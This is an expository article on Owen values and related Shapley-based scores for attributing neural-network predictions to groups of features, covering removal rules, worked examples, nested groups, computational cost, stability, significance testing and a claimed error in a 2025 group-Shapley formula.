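# Owen values for groups of features, concept-level attribution in neural networks, and tests of their statistical significance

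## Shapley values, feature removal and significance tests

The Owen value is a rule for fairly dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among participants who belong to groups. Guillermo Owen published it in 1977 as an extension of the Shapley value, the best-known rule of this kind for participants who act individually. As Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it, the groups first bargain with one another, and the members of each group then share what their group obtained, using the Shapley value at both levels.

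Machine learning researchers have since borrowed this family of rules to explain the output of models such as neural networks. The participants become pieces of the input (pixels, words, columns of a table) and the proceeds become the model's prediction. Groups are useful here because people can interpret the credit for a striped region of an image more easily than ten thousand separate credits for its pixels. But credit estimated from data could be an accident of the sample, a problem the 1977 paper does not address. Other authors developed significance tests for this decades later, including Wang, Chen and Giudici, who published a chi-square test for grouped Shapley values in 2025.

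### The Shapley value

A cooperative game models a joint effort by a set N of n players. Any subset S of the players is a coalition. The value function v gives the amount v(S) that a coalition's members could earn without the other players, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the amount i adds by joining, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A player's marginal contribution depends on which players have already joined, which makes fair division hard. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 therefore adds 7 to the empty coalition but only 2 to the coalition of the other two. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution is to average what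 each player adds on joining over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

| Player | Adds when first (2 of the 6 orders) | Adds when second (1 order each) | Adds when last (2 orders) | Average (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 7 | 7 after player 2, 7 after player 3 | 2 | 5.33 |
| Player 2 | 11 | 11 after player 1, 9 after player 3 | 4 | 8.33 |
| Player 3 | 14 | 14 after player 1, 12 after player 2 | 7 | 11.33 |

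The general formula collects the orders in which the same coalition S happens to precede player i:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Since there are 2ⁿ coalitions, nobody computes the sum exactly for more than a modest number of players, and in practice software samples some of the orders or coalitions.

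Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N), the value of the whole set of players. If the empty coalition has a value other than zero, they add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition without them receive the same payoff.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
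- Linearity: if the same players take part in two games, their payoffs in the sum of the games are the sums of their payoffs, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the payoffs by it.

Some texts count three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, which follows Shapley's own list, covers both efficiency and null players with one axiom. The axiom requires that if only members of a coalition T affect the value, their payoffs add up to v(T). Adding an outsider to T doesn't change that total, so the outsider's payoff must be zero.

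### From a prediction to a game

Let f be a trained model and x an input with features x₁ to xₙ. To explain f(x), we treat the features as the players and define v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are present. But most models require a value for every feature, as *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out, so a feature can't simply be left out. The paper catalogues 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and that differ, among other things, in what they substitute for the removed features.

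Three ways of filling in the values of removed features matter for what follows. X is an input drawn at random from the data, and E is an average over such draws.

- Conditional removal: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. This is the average output over inputs that agree with x on the features in S.
- Marginal removal, also called interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The features in S keep their values from x, and the others take values from random inputs, whether or not the combination makes sense.
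- Fixed-baseline removal: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest). The absent features take their values from one reference input b, such as a black image.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example that can be worked by hand. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores its second feature. In the data, the two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with probability one half each. For the input (1, 1), the games and their Shapley values are as follows. The baseline row, an addition to their example, uses the reference input (0, 0).

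| Removal | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With (1, 1) as the baseline, every entry of the game would be 1 and neither feature would get any credit.

All four axioms hold in every row of this table, including the row where a feature that the model does not use receives half the credit. This is possible because the axioms are conditions on v, which depends on the removal rule as well as on f. Under conditional removal, x₂ is not a null player, because learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1 and so raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness theorem cannot single out one attribution for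 a prediction, because it gives one attribution per value function and there are many value functions to choose from. They also point out that an auditor who uses conditional removal to check that a loan model ignores a protected attribute may find credit on that attribute even though the model does not use it.

Researchers disagree about which rule is right. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output in the sense that someone can set one by hand, and setting x₁ by hand does not change the distribution of x₂. Covert and colleagues, however, prove that for a model that estimates probabilities or expected values, conditional removal is the only extension to partial inputs that obeys the laws of probability under the data's distribution. These results are compatible because marginal removal suits the question of what the model's computation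 depends on, while conditional removal suits the question of what each feature reveals about the output.

Each rule also has practical weaknesses. Marginal removal feeds the model inputs that may never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 in the example. That is harmless for f = x₁, but a trained network's output at such points is extrapolation. Conditional removal needs a distribution that, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, is typically unknown, so it has to be approximated. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the raw training data serve as the distribution and every feature value of x is unique in them, all features get equal credit regardless of the model. A fixed baseline needs no distribution, but it can also produce inputs that never occur. For example, explaining (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0) means running the model on x₁ = 1 with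 x₂ = 0. The credits are also highly sensitive to the choice of baseline, as Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*.

Conditional and marginal removal give the same game if the features are independent. Otherwise the Shapley values differ, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and neighbouring pixels or words are strongly dependent. Marginal removal is more common in practice, according to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP framework, introduced in 2017, started from the conditional definition, but the most widely used software for it computes the marginal one.

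### One input or many

The attributions described so far are local, meaning that each concerns one input. Measuring whether a feature matters to the model in general requires a global summary over many inputs. The signed mean E[φᵢ(X)] averages the attributions, so positive and negative values cancel. The mean absolute value E|φᵢ(X)| averages their magnitudes, and the mean square E[φᵢ(X)²] averages their squares.

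In the two-feature example with marginal removal, x₁ gets a Shapley value of +1/2 at the input (1, 1) and −1/2 at the input (0, 0). Its signed mean is therefore zero, although x₁ alone determines the output. The mean absolute value is 1/2 and the mean square is 1/4. Under conditional removal, every feature's signed mean over the data is exactly zero for any model. By linearity, the signed mean is the Shapley value of the averaged game, and the average of v(S) over the data equals the model's average output for every S, so adding a feature never changes the averaged game's value. The signed mean can be nonzero under conditional removal only if the analyst averages over inputs from a different distribution, such as the images of a single class.

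Whitehouse and colleagues describe the mean absolute value and the mean square as the two most common global summaries. Positive and negative credits do not cancel in either, but the two can rank features differently. Suppose one feature gets a credit of 10 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest, while another gets 0.1 on every input. Both have a mean absolute value of 0.1, but their mean squares are 1 and 0.01.

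Shapley values can also measure global importance directly, without first explaining individual predictions. Art B. Owen, a statistician at Stanford and not the Owen of Owen values, proposed in 2014 to let v(S) be the variance of the model's output that the features in S explain, Var(E[ f(X) | X_S ]). The Shapley values then divide the total variance of the output among the features, instead of a single prediction. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for using this game when the inputs are correlated. No feature can have a negative share, because knowing one more feature never reduces the variance explained. As with conditional removal, a feature that the model ignores can still get credit. For example, if f = x₁ and the two features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ, then x₂ gets ρ²/2 and x₁ gets 1 − ρ²/2.

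Statisticians call these variance shares Shapley effects. They differ from Owen values, which come from Guillermo Owen and are defined by how they treat groups, whatever quantity v measures. The names can be confusing. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) mentions "Shapley-Owen interaction effects", a different measure that captures synergy and antagonism among inputs. Art Owen also pioneered empirical likelihood, a general method for building confidence intervals, so a reader who sees the name Owen beside a significance test could easily think of the wrong person.

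### What a significance test does

In a study of 3,735 case reviews, many by professional fraud analysts, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that Shapley explanations made reviewers more confident but did not improve their decisions. This is one reason to check how much of an attribution is noise.

For a given model, a given input and an exactly computed value function v, the Shapley value is a fixed number, with no random variation. Sampling introduces chance. A global summary depends on which inputs were sampled, and a Shapley value estimated from sampled feature orderings has an additional error that more computing time can reduce. If the model is used as an estimate of the real-world relation between features and outcome, the training data are also a source of chance.

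A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement about the whole population of inputs, usually that some quantity is zero. The analyst computes a statistic from the sample and then its p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.05.

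Size and power describe how well a test works. Size is how often the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, and power is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. A test with a threshold of 0.05 and the correct size wrongly rejects in about 50 of every 1,000 cases where the null hypothesis is true. Power depends on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis, how noisy the attributions are and the number of inputs, so a failure to reject may mean only that the sample was small.

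The two-feature model shows why the exact null hypothesis matters. Take 100 inputs, of which 54 are (1, 1) and 46 are (0, 0), and test whether the signed mean for x₁ under marginal removal is zero. The sample mean is 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.05, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.42. The test correctly does not reject, because the signed mean is zero, but it would be a serious mistake to report that x₁ is unimportant. *CLE-SH* (2024), a software package for interpreting SHAP values, also uses a one-sample t-test of a zero mean, but first sorts the attributions by the value of the feature. Among the inputs with x₁ = 1, the null hypothesis is false because every attribution is +1/2.

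A confidence interval gives more information than a decision to reject or not. It is a range computed from the sample by a procedure that, over repeated samples, captures the true value at a stated rate, commonly 95%. In the example, it runs from about −0.06 to 0.14. A test at the 0.05 threshold corresponds to checking whether the hypothesised value lies outside the 95% interval. For regression models, *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) provides an interval for each variable's share of the variance explained and a test of the null hypothesis that two variables have equal shares. Both rely on a proof that the distribution of the estimated shares approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. Guarantees in the field are usually of this large-sample kind, and with a finite sample the true size of a test can be well above or below its nominal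 threshold.

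## The Owen value divides credit between groups, then within them

Suppose an image classifier scores photographs for "zebra", and an analyst cuts one photograph into three patches. Patches 1 and 2 show stripes, and patch 3 shows a mane. The score is 1 if the mane patch and at least one striped patch are present, and 0 otherwise. The analyst wants to know how much of the score to credit to stripes.

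One option is to compute the ordinary Shapley values and add up those of patches 1 and 2. Patch 3 raises the score from 0 to 1 in the four of six possible orders where at least one stripes patch comes before it, so it gets 2/3. Patch 1 raises the score only in the order 3, 1, 2, and patch 2 only in the order 3, 2, 1, so each gets 1/6. Stripes therefore get 1/3 in total, half as much as the mane, although a score of 1 requires both. The stripes patches get less credit because either can replace the other.

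### Groups and the quotient game

To use the Owen value, the analyst first divides the n players into m groups, B₁ to Bₘ, with each player in exactly one group. Owen called these groups "a priori unions". The value is defined for any such grouping, whether or not it is sensible.

The quotient game treats each whole group as one player. The value of a set R of groups is

w(R) = v(union of the groups in R).

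In the example, the groups are stripes = {1, 2} and mane = {3}. Each group is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 1, so each group's Shapley value in the quotient game is 1/2.

The second step divides the 1/2 for stripes between patches 1 and 2. Owen did this with an internal game played by the members of one group. The value of a subset S of group Bₖ in this game is the Shapley value that S would get in the quotient game if it replaced Bₖ, with the rest of Bₖ absent. The members' Owen values are their Shapley values in the internal game. Either patch alone could still combine with the mane, so each is worth 1/2 alone, and both together are also worth 1/2. Whichever patch comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4 on average. The Owen values of the three patches are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

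### The formula and the orders behind it

He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, write both steps as one formula. For a player i in group Bₖ, which has b members, it is

Owᵢ(v) = Σ_R Σ_T [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |T|! (b − |T| − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ].

Here R runs over all sets of groups that leave out Bₖ, Q is the union of the groups in R, and T runs over all sets of members of Bₖ other than i. The first bracket is the fraction of the m! group orderings in which exactly the groups in R come before Bₖ. The second is the fraction of the b! orderings of Bₖ's members in which exactly the members of T come before i. For patch 1, the only nonzero term is the one where R contains the mane and T is empty, and it equals 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4.

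Like the Shapley value, the Owen value is the average of what a player adds on joining, but only over the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively.

| Order of arrival | Stripes patches together? | Patch that raises the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | No | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | No | 3 |

The Owen value leaves out the last two orders, where the mane comes between the stripes patches. The mane gets the credit in both, so leaving them out lowers its share from 2/3 to 1/2.

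He and colleagues also express the value using Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a set of players is the value it creates beyond what its smaller subsets account for, so v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside S. In the example, {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have a dividend of 1. The full set has a dividend of −1, which corrects the double count when both stripes patches are present. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the set. The Owen value splits it equally among the groups with members in the set, and then equally among those members within each group. Both rules split the dividends of the two pairs in half, so they differ only in how they split the −1. The Shapley value assigns −1/3 to each patch, while the Owen value assigns −1/2 to the mane and −1/4 to each stripes patch. The mane therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 under the Shapley value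 and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2 under the Owen value.

Owen values depend heavily on the choice of groups. Grouping patch 1 with the mane and leaving patch 2 alone changes the Owen values of the three patches to 1/4, 0 and 3/4. Patch 2 gets nothing because the other group already achieves the full score without it. Grouping patch 2 with the mane instead gives 0, 1/4 and 3/4. The average over these two groupings and the original one is 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which is the ordinary Shapley value. *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) presents the Shapley value as an average of Owen values in general. This holds when the average treats all players alike, because choosing a random grouping and then a random order that keeps each group together makes every order of the players equally likely.

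### More patches of the same concept

Now suppose there are k stripes patches, any one of which is enough. Under the Shapley value, the mane gets the credit unless it arrives first, which happens in 1/(k + 1) of the orders. The stripes patches therefore get 1/(k + 1) in total, and this total shrinks as the analyst cuts the striped region into more pieces. If the score instead required the mane and all k stripes patches, every patch would get 1/(k + 1), and the total for stripes would grow with k.

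| Number of stripes patches | Summed Shapley credit if any one is enough | Summed Shapley credit if all are necessary | Owen total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| k | 1/(k + 1) | k/(k + 1) | 1/2 |

The Owen total stays at 1/2 because the quotient game is the same in every row and both cases. This is an advantage if the number of patches only reflects how the software happened to divide the image. But it also hides whether the model needs the whole striped region to be visible or only a small part of it. The individual Owen values don't show this either, since each stripes patch gets 1/(2k) in both cases.

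### Owen's five axioms

Owen's 1977 paper showed that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency, the null-player axiom and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums of games) carry over from the Shapley value. The other two replace Shapley's single symmetry axiom:

- Symmetry within groups: two members of the same group get equal values if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition without them.
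- Symmetry between groups: two groups get equal totals if they make the same marginal contributions in the quotient game.

Under these two axioms, interchangeable players in different groups can receive unequal credit. If the score required all three patches of the original example, the patches would be interchangeable and the Shapley value would give each 1/3. The Owen value would still give them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

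Users of attributions have more reason to reject symmetry between groups than any other axiom. It gives a group of one patch the same total as a group of a hundred if the two play the same role in the quotient game. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, discuss an awkward result called the Harsanyi paradox. In a game that requires every player, players get less credit if they form a group. For example, when the score requires all three patches, patches 1 and 2 get 2/3 between them as individuals but only 1/2 as a group.

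Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study two alternatives that weight each group by its number of members. With such weights, stripes would get 2/3 again when all three patches are necessary. I would still consider them a poor choice for image patches, because they make credit depend again on how finely the analyst cuts the image. With k redundant stripes patches, stripes would get k/(k + 1) of the credit, so more cuts would raise its share with no change in the model. Size weights make more sense when the number of members is meaningful, as it is for constituencies of voters.

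Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), in *The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure*, question whether the null-player axiom should apply within groups, since a family may reasonably share its income with a child who earns nothing. This objection is weaker for attributions, because crediting a patch that never changes the score would mislead the reader.

### Groups that cannot cooperate

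In 1974, Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze proposed a different value for players in groups. Their value treats the groups as isolated, so the members of each group share only what that group can achieve alone. Formally, it is the Shapley value of v restricted to the coalitions inside the group. In the zebra example, the stripes and the mane each score 0 alone, so every patch gets 0 and the score of 1 remains unexplained.

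*The proportional partitional Shapley value* (Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues, 2014) compares the Aumann-Drèze and Owen values in a game about gloves. Player 1 has two right gloves, players 2 and 3 have one left glove each, and every matching pair is worth 1. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, the Aumann-Drèze value gives the players 1/2, 1/2 and 0, a total of 1. The Owen value gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which adds up to the full value of 2.

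The Aumann-Drèze value suits groups that work separately. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues give the example of companies that receive public money for projects they cannot merge. The Owen value fits neural networks better, because a network usually processes all parts of an input together and interactions between concepts are part of what its users want to explain. The two values agree if the groups don't interact, meaning that v(S) is always the sum of what each group's members in S would earn without the other groups.

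### Group totals do not depend on the division within groups

The Owen values in a group add up to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game. Take any order that keeps the groups together, and let Q be the union of the groups that arrive before Bₖ. The first member of Bₖ changes the value from v(Q) to a new level, the second starts from that level, and so on until the value reaches v(Q ∪ Bₖ). The intermediate levels cancel, so the members together add v(Q ∪ Bₖ) − v(Q), which is what the group adds in the quotient game. All orders of the groups are equally likely, so averaging gives the group's Shapley value. The argument fails for the ordinary Shapley value because outsiders can arrive between two members of a group.

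A significance test of group totals therefore never uses Owen's division within groups. Any other division of the same totals would give the same test statistic and p-value. Calvo and Gutiérrez give an example with four players in the groups {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both players 1 and 2. The Owen values are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Calvo and Gutiérrez's own value, which gives more credit to weak members of a group, assigns 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 and 0. Players 2 and 3 together get 1/2 in both cases. A test of whether their total is zero is thus a test of an ordinary Shapley value in a game whose three players are the groups. Owen's within-group rule matters only if the analyst wants to test individual members, such as one patch of stripes.

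Group totals can also be less sensitive to the removal rule. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that conditional and marginal removal give the same quotient game if the groups are statistically independent, however strongly the features within a group depend on each other. For example, if the two identical features in the earlier model f = x₁ form a single group, the group's total at the input (1, 1) is 1/2 under either rule, although the two rules divide it differently between the features.

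Miroshnikov and colleagues also tested this idea on simulated data, where the outcome was 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, and x₁ moved almost in step with x₂. They trained two gradient-boosting models, which combine many decision trees, on the same 25,000 samples. The models made similar predictions, but one did not use x₁ and the other used it heavily. Under marginal removal, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two models' credits was about 0.18 for x₁ and 0.19 for x₂, but only about 0.05 for the group {x₁, x₂}. Concepts in photographs are harder to handle because they are rarely independent of one another. Zebras have both stripes and manes, so the theorem's condition fails in the running example.

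### Groups within groups

Owen's 1977 paper suggested that a group could contain closer-knit subgroups (quoted in Besner, 2018, *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values*). *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Winter, 1989) turned this suggestion into a value for any number of levels. The Shapley rule first divides the total among the top-level groups, then divides each group's share among its subgroups, and so on down to individual players. In terms of orders, the members of every group at every level must arrive consecutively.

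Suppose the zebra photograph has a third stripes patch, on a leg, and the analyst splits stripes into a flank subgroup (patches 1 and 2) and a leg subgroup (the new patch). Any one stripes patch is still enough. Stripes and the mane each get 1/2, and the stripes credit is split equally between the flank and the leg, at 1/4 each. Patches 1 and 2 therefore get 1/8 each, while the leg patch gets the full 1/4. Without the subgroups, each of the three stripes patches would get 1/6. Adding subgroups changes the credit for individual patches but not the total for stripes.

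The rule for group totals also holds at every level, which Besner calls the level game property. The values in a group add up to what the group would get if all the groups at that level acted as single players. An analyst can therefore report credit for the stripes, the flank or single patches, and the figures will be consistent.

### The saving in model evaluations

Computing the group totals requires evaluating 2ᵐ coalitions, where m is the number of groups, instead of the 2ⁿ required for the Shapley values of n features. Computing the Owen values within one group of b members requires 2ᵐ⁻¹ × 2ᵇ coalitions, because every other group is either entirely present or entirely absent. With 20 patches in five groups of four, the Shapley values require 1,048,576 coalitions, the group totals require 32, and the Owen values of all 20 patches require 1,152, counting coalitions shared between groups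 once.

Each of these coalitions may require many runs of the model, such as 1,000 runs under marginal removal when the missing features are filled in from 1,000 background inputs. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, avoid this by sampling coalitions and background inputs together. Each draw picks a random set of other groups, a random subset of the player's own group and a random background input, then compares the model's output with and without the player. The average difference over K draws has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

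A single level of groups leaves too many coalitions for large inputs. If an image has 1,024 patches in 32 groups of 32, the Owen values for just one group require 2⁶³ coalitions. Nested groups reduce the number much further. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, splits the image into two regions, each of those into two more, and so on. The sibling region at each split is either entirely present or entirely absent, with equal weight. After d rounds of splitting, there are 2ᵈ patches with 2ᵈ possible surroundings each, so the number of evaluations is on the order of 4ᵈ, or n² for n patches. For 1,024 patches that is about a million evaluations, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for exact Shapley values. A million evaluations is still a lot for a large network, so the software sets a fixed limit and splits only the regions with the most credit.

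Rashid and colleagues call the Owen value an approximation of the Shapley value and refer to their results simply as Shapley values. This can mislead, because the two values can differ even when both are calculated exactly. In the zebra example, the stripes total is 1/2 under one rule and 1/3 under the other.

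## Other ways to score a group, and when they disagree

The group total is one of several Shapley-based scores for a group of features. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proposed it for explaining predictions and compared it with the simpler practice of computing a Shapley value for every feature and adding up the values in each group. A third score, the generalised Shapley value, comes from a 2007 game theory paper by Jean-Luc Marichal and colleagues.

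For a group B with b members, when n features fall into m groups, the formulas are:

- Group total: Σ_R [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(Q ∪ B) − v(Q) ], where R runs over all sets of other groups and Q is the union of the groups in R.
- Sum of members' values: Σ φᵢ(v) over the members i of B, where φᵢ is the ordinary Shapley value.
- Generalised Shapley value: Σ_T [ |T|! (n − b − |T|)! / (n − b + 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ B) − v(T) ], where T runs over all sets of features outside B, including sets that contain only part of another group.

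The generalised Shapley value is the Shapley value B would get if its members merged into one player and all other features stayed separate. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) calls it the Merge Shapley value and points out that scores of this type use only coalitions that contain all of B or none of it. *Coopetitive Index* (2025) lists a variant, the generalised Banzhaf value, that gives every set of features outside B the same weight.

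The three scores already differ for the zebra classifier, which needs the mane patch and at least one of two stripes patches.

| Score | Stripes | Mane | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum of members' values | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Generalised Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

The generalised scores add up to 7/6, although the prediction is 1, because the formula scores the stripes in a game with two players (the merged stripes and the mane) but scores the mane in a game with three. Jullum and colleagues consider the generalised value suitable for a different question, which is whether players gain by merging. The stripe patches gain here, since they get 1/2 when merged and a total of 1/3 when separate.

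Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum of members' values, which takes longer to compute and is not a Shapley value of the groups. I think this is too strong. Ordinary Shapley values do not depend on the grouping, so an analyst who wants to try several groupings of the same image may prefer sums, even though the sums change with how finely the image is divided.

In the later workshop paper *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas write that they know of no general result for converting feature-wise Shapley values into group totals. The feature-wise values do not contain enough information for such a conversion. For example, an additive model in which the three patches contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 has the same Shapley values as the zebra classifier, but its group total for stripes is 1/3, while the classifier's is 1/2.

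### When grouping before and after the computation agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the group total equals the sum of members' values under conditional removal if two conditions hold:

- The model is additive across groups, meaning that f(x) is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group.
- The groups are statistically independent of each other.

Together, these conditions ensure that what a group's features add does not depend on which features from other groups are present. Adding other groups' features between two members of a group therefore makes no difference, and both scores equal the group's own function at x minus that function's average over the data. The generalised Shapley value is also the same, because the contribution it averages is constant.

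Even when the model is additive, a group's total can differ from the sum of its features' Shapley values. Suppose three features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), knowing any one feature is enough to determine the prediction, so v is 1/2 for the empty coalition and 1 for every other coalition. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, each group total is 1/4. But each feature has a Shapley value of 1/6, so the sums are 1/3 for {1, 2} and 1/6 for {3}.

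The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Jullum and colleagues ran simulations to see what happens when the conditions fail. They drew ten normally distributed features with correlations between 0 and 0.9, and divided them into either three groups (of four, four and two features) or five pairs. Some models were linear and others summed cosines of the features. Each type had versions without interactions, with interactions inside groups, and with interactions between groups. They scaled each model's output to a standard deviation of 1, then measured the average absolute difference between the two scores on 100 test inputs.

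In the linear models, the difference grew with the correlation, but interactions between groups did not increase it. It also tended to be larger with three groups than with five. When the correlation inside groups was fixed at 0.87, the scores stayed close as long as the correlation between groups was small. In the cosine models with interactions between groups, the difference was large even at zero correlation, and stronger correlation did not increase it.

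Harsanyi dividends explain the linear result. If two features from different groups have a joint dividend, each group gets half of it under either rule. The rules can give different results only for dividends of three or more features, such as the −1 in the zebra example. When features are independent, a model whose interactions involve only two features at a time has no such dividends.

This argument also applies to the cosine models, whose interactions have the form ab + ab² + a²b. When the features are independent, the two scores for these models should be exactly equal, so the large difference in the simulation must have another cause. One possible cause is estimation error, because Jullum and colleagues approximated each conditional expectation with 1,000 random draws. Their simulations are good evidence that correlation between groups matters, but not that non-linear interactions between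 pairs of features matter.

### Stability when the model changes slightly

Ideally, a score changes little when someone retrains a model and gets almost the same predictions. Miroshnikov and colleagues define the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs on the data. They prove that, under conditional removal, the distance between the two models' Shapley values never exceeds the distance between the models.

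Marginal removal offers no such guarantee, because two models that make the same predictions on real inputs can still disagree on the unrealistic ones it creates. Miroshnikov and colleagues illustrate this with the models

f(x) = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃,

where the features have mean zero and x₁ and x₂ are almost equal. Every α between 0 and 1 gives nearly the same predictions. But under marginal removal, the credit for feature 1 is (1 + α)x₁, which doubles as α goes from 0 to 1, while the credit for feature 2 falls from x₂ to zero. The group {1, 2} gets about 2x₁ whatever α is.

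If the groups are independent, group totals are the same under either removal rule, so totals computed with marginal removal are as stable as those computed with conditional removal. Summing the members' individual values is less reliable because the sum can depend on the removal rule. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example f = x₂x₃, where x₃ is independent of the other two features and all means are zero. The group total for {1, 2} is x₂x₃/2 under either rule. The sum of the members' values is also x₂x₃/2 under marginal removal, but it is x₂x₃/3 under conditional removal if x₁ and x₂ are identical.

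The guarantee covers group totals but not the Owen values of individual members, which still vary with α in the example above. It also weakens if the groups depend on each other, because it then requires that the two models give the same outputs on artificial inputs that combine groups from different data points, such as the mane from one photograph and the flank from another.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also trained five gradient-boosting models on simulated data that differed only in how much noise separated x₁ from x₂. The models' outputs were all close to the true function, at distances of 0.056 to 0.071. Under marginal removal, however, the credit for x₁ differed from its credit under the true function by 0.067 to 0.674, depending on the model. The credit for the group {x₁, x₂} differed by 0.027 to 0.044.

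In real data on credit card defaults, a client's credit limit ranked above each of six monthly bill amounts but below the six as a group. This is not evidence that scoring a group as a whole is better than summing its members' individual scores, because the sum of six modest scores might also have put the bills ahead.

### An error in the 2025 formula

Wang, Chen and Giudici (2025), in *Group Shapley with Robust Significance Testing*, present their score as building on groupShapley and satisfying the efficiency axiom. For a group G in the full feature set F, they print the formula

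φ_G = Σ_M [ |M|! (|F| − |M| − |G|)! / |F|! ] × [ v(M ∪ G) − v(M) ],

where M runs over all sets of features outside G. The weights in an average should add up to 1, but these add up to (|F| − |G| + 1)! / |F|!. For a group of two among four features, the weight is 2/24 for the empty set, 1/24 for each of the two other features alone, and 2/24 for both together. The sum is 6/24, or 1/4.

Suppose each of four features adds 1 to a prediction of 4. If the features are split into two pairs, each pair should get 2, but the formula gives each pair 1/2, which leaves 3 of the 4 unexplained. The weights are correct for a group of one feature and shrink rapidly as groups grow. With 98 features, the number in Wang and colleagues' data on defaulted bonds, the weights add up to 1/98 for a group of two and to less than 10⁻¹⁷ for a group of ten. A ranking based on this formula would mostly reflect group size,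 with the smallest groups on top.

Changing the denominator from |F|! to (|F| − |G| + 1)! makes the weights add up to 1 and gives the generalised Shapley value. This is still not Owen's group total, because M can contain part of another group. The scores also still need not add up to the prediction. Owen's group total uses only sets M that are unions of whole groups, and its weights count groups instead of features.

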